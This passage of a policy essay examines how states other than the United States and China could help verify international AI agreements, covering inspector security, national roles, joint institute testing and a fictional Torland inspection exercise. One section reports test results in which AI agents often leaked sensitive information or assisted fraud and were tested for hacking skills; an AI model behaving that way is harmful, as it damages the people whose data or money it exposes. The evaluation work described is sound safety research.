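Their most serious worry is theft of a model's weights. Each extra country that sends inspectors gives another intelligence service a chance to recruit one of them.

Inspectors could also learn military secrets without access to the model weights. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) explains that checks on a training run might reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and which data centres do national-security work. Even a series of passes on narrow checks, combined with satellite images and electricity data, could show when a laboratory runs its experiments.

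AI companies would worry that inspections could reveal their secrets to competitors. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest groups of chips.

*AI needs trust*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, argues that Australia would make a good verifier because it has no frontier companies to favour and no frontier programme that stolen secrets could improve. The second reason is weaker than the first, because Australians are developing their own models far behind the frontier, and these developers have plenty to gain from other developers' methods.

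More participants could also slow decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would start with only the United States and China on its executive council and keep the number of parties small so that the agreement could adapt quickly. That is an advantage if the limits need frequent revision.

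### Five possible roles

| Role | Work | Access needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint researcher | Designing seals, meters and trusted computers, and trying to defeat them | Ordinary chips, a harmless model and shared designs | The leading states may ignore the results |
| Supplier of inspectors | Counting chips, checking seals and choosing samples | Declared data centres and pass-or-fail results | The leading states have to admit them |
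| Neutral host for equipment | Guarding machines or records for both sides | Custody of sealed equipment, without the means to read its contents | Both sides have to trust the host |
| Maker of chips or chip tools | Reporting sales and building in security features | Its own companies' designs and sales records | Buyers may suspect hidden functions |
| Member of a governing body | Judging disputed findings and revising the rules | Inspectors' reports, and sometimes the evidence behind them | Existing members decide who joins |

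Australia is an example of a country that could start by doing research. According to a Lowy Institute essay, it has 160 data centres and 90 more in development. The essay suggests voluntary trials of monitoring equipment in operating data centres. Australia has an office that verifies nuclear and chemical agreements and a new AI Safety Institute, but nothing connects them. The essay proposes that the two plan a research programme together.

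Australia also has diplomatic experience. In 1996, when a single state could block the nuclear test-ban talks, Australia took the draft treaty directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. This is an encouraging example of a country without nuclear weapons helping to get a treaty adopted, although the treaty has still not entered into force. The Lowy Institute concedes that China is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral, so it sees Australia as one contributor to a multinational body.

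A neutral host is harder to find. If inspectors kept their trusted computer in a third country, the company would have to send its weights there, increasing the risk of theft. A third country could more safely store the timestamped codes computed from a data centre's traffic, because the codes would be of little use to a thief. Storing them there would stop either side from rewriting its records later. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes a different role for Australia, hosting the computers that train American frontier models. Inspectors would then need to visit Australia, which could hardly serve as neutral ground.

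Countries that make chips have something to bargain with. Forethought, a research organization, lists the United Kingdom, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as democracies with influence over AI. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider control of an essential part of the supply chain valuable in almost every future they examine. Inspectors could also use chipmakers' sales records to find undeclared chips. If manufacturers had shipped 100,000 chips to a country that declared 92,000, inspectors could ask about the other 8,000.

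But a chipmaker can also cheat by building in a hidden function, so Baker and colleagues look at ways to detect such functions in large numbers of chips. Another problem is that Forethought advises these countries to use the United States' need for their help in beating China as leverage. A country that did this might gain influence in Washington, but China would have little reason to trust that country's sales records or inspectors.

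A country's bargaining power would probably matter more on a governing body than its exposure to harm. In its draft, MIRI expects to admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Komaitis would connect many expert bodies rather than have a single overseer, much as separate organizations manage the internet's standards and addresses. That arrangement suits testing and research but is less suited to disputes over cheating, where somebody has to decide whether a state broke the rules.

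*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an international agency that could grow out of the existing AI summits and network of government AI institutes, with trial inspections of data centres in a later phase. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed permanent independent evaluators inside the major AI companies, according to Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026).

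The United States and China may settle many questions about AI verification between themselves. Their presidents' summit in May 2026 produced plans for government talks on AI, although only Beijing formally announced them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) recommended research on verification that both countries could trust, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. If other states want their methods considered, they need to test some before the US-China talks reach inspections.

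### What government institutes have tested together

Nine countries and the European Union already cooperate through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. An early joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

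The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, all the members except the United States. One group, led by Singapore, used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases. The institutes also had two other models grade the agents. These models disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages.

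A second group, led by Britain, tested AI agents' hacking skills. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low. The institutes had chosen to study their own methods more than the models, and they reported these faults with the results. Warhead researchers have seldom been as open about error rates.

In 2026 the network focused on shared guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that it completed its first document on good practice around a July meeting in Seoul. The members are not neutral experts. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". In October Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's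 *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

This work does not verify an agreement, because the institutes tested how a model behaves, whereas a treaty inspector would have to find out how it was trained and whether other models exist. A company could break a training limit of 10²⁶ operations and produce a model that passes every safety test, or obey the limit and produce one that helps with fraud. The institutes also had access to the models they tested, and nobody was hiding others from them.

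Both kinds of work are needed when an agreement says that a company may run only models that have passed certain tests. Inspectors would then have to show that the model on the company's chips is the one the institute tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims that verification tools might check. Amodo builds such tools, so it would benefit from demand for them.

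### Torland builds a data centre

States could rehearse an AI inspection much as Britain and Norway rehearsed inspecting warhead dismantlement. The exercise described here is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Torland, the fictional host, now has a small data centre with 64 chips. It declares that it will train one language model with 5 × 10²¹ operations, using only old novels. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes

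5 × 10²¹ ÷ (64 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 195,000 seconds, or about 54 hours

Luvania's inspectors have to check the size of the run and the text it used. Engineers from a non-leading state play the hosts, and staff from the leading states' governments and AI companies play the inspectors. This reverses their likely roles under a treaty, so the company staff would learn how little an inspector can conclude from a green light. The teams could later swap roles and repeat the exercise with an unhelpful host.

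The model is harmless, but the planners give the hosts invented secrets to protect, including a training setting with eight possible values. The planners change the setting before every round, and the inspectors have to guess it at the end. Over 40 rounds, random guessing would be right about five times, so 15 correct guesses would be strong evidence of a leak. In the 2009 exercise, by contrast, the Norwegian hosts could only say they believed they had revealed nothing.

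The most important change from 2009 is that the hosts must cheat in 20 of the 40 rounds, which a referee picks secretly. They might disguise extra training as work for customers, falsify part of the record, or start from a model already trained elsewhere. The inspectors know that cheating is possible, but not when or how. After each round, they report whether the evidence is consistent with the declaration, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive.

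| Illustrative result | Rate to publish | Range consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors accuse an honest host in 1 of 20 rounds | 5% false alarms | 0.1% to 25% |
| Inspectors miss the cheating in 5 of 20 rounds | 25% missed | 9% to 49% |

The ranges are wide because there were only 20 rounds. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 1%, the inspectors would need about 300 honest rounds with no false alarms. At 54 hours each, these would take one data centre about 22 months. Ten countries with identical equipment could finish in about ten weeks, which is a practical reason to involve more countries.

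The planners would have to decide how much to publish. Canada's AI institute, in an essay that UK AISI summarizes, favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone cause harm. Here that would mean publishing error rates and equipment designs, but withholding instructions for any cheating method that worked until someone had fixed the weakness. Daley also recommends disclosing who paid for the tests and having another team repeat them.

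Some of this work has begun. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site in a research cluster, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes both failures and successes. A joint exercise would add national teams, secrets to protect, and disputes over access. It would still not reveal faults that appear only when 100,000 chips work together, or test whether inspectors could find a data centre that Torland had never declared.

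### Eight years for a detector

Britain and Norway started work in 2007 and still described their detector as a research tool in 2015. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring for the test-ban treaty. Forecasters now expect major advances in AI within a few years, so an AI verification project that moved at either pace could finish too late to matter. Daley wants short cycles of joint testing, which could begin as unofficial or parallel national exercises.

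Software should make some of the work much faster. The British and Norwegian partners did not measure real plutonium until 2012, while an AI team can rent chips and train a small model within days. The team can replay one training record thousands of times, with a different cheat in each copy. If a test exposes a fault in the checking program, a programmer can fix it at every site the same day.

Quick corrections are less welcome in a treaty because, after each new version, the host has to check again that the program leaks nothing and the inspectors that its reports are accurate. At some point the parties would have to stop improving the program so that both could finish examining it.

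Hardware will take longer. Engineers have to design secure chips and cases, manufacture them and give hostile experts time to try to break them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and a few months of attacks by a small team cannot show that equipment would withstand such an effort. Data centres are also being built now, and monitoring equipment is easier to install during construction than afterwards.

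Governments also need time to pass laws that give inspectors access, recruit inspectors and agree on what counts as a violation. They could start early with physical inspection, which can often substitute for equipment that is not ready.

However, a larger project with a deadline could move faster than the nuclear work did. The British programme was small, and no negotiation depended on its results. But more money would not remove the need for each side to examine the other's equipment.

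### What would replace the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supported Norway's argument that disarmament was its concern too. Article I set out what both partners must not share. AI has no comparable treaty. The United States and China have no treaty duty to limit frontier AI, and other states have not promised not to develop it.

This makes cooperation legally simpler in one respect. If a Norwegian inspector accidentally saw part of an American model's weights, neither country would breach a treaty like the NPT, although the company might lose a valuable secret. But Norway would also have no treaty to cite if the United States refused to let the inspector in.

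A bargain would have to offer something to states that accept limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and an AI agreement could similarly promise access to safe models or computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency that would share AI's benefits as well as carry out inspections. States could also bargain one contract at a time. The United States Studies Centre wants Australia to make American data-centre construction there conditional on access to the models. Australia could ask for inspections in the same contracts, but a country without land, energy or chips to offer would have less to trade.

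MIRI's draft treaty would impose more equal duties than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the United States and China would have to stop advancing towards superintelligence along with everyone else. Control would be less equal, because those two countries would start as the only members of the executive council. The draft has procedures for disputes, amendments and withdrawal. It also provides for sanctions and allows "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. A small country would have more reason than the United States or China to fear being targeted.

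Voluntary promises are easier to obtain. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in pledging to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents. Such a pledge can establish habits, but it gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a data centre.

States without leading AI companies could also commit first to opening their own large data centres to one another's inspectors. This would not restrict what the United States and China do at home. But Daley notes that even an agreement between those two would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services, and inspections in those countries would make it harder for either to move a prohibited training run abroad.
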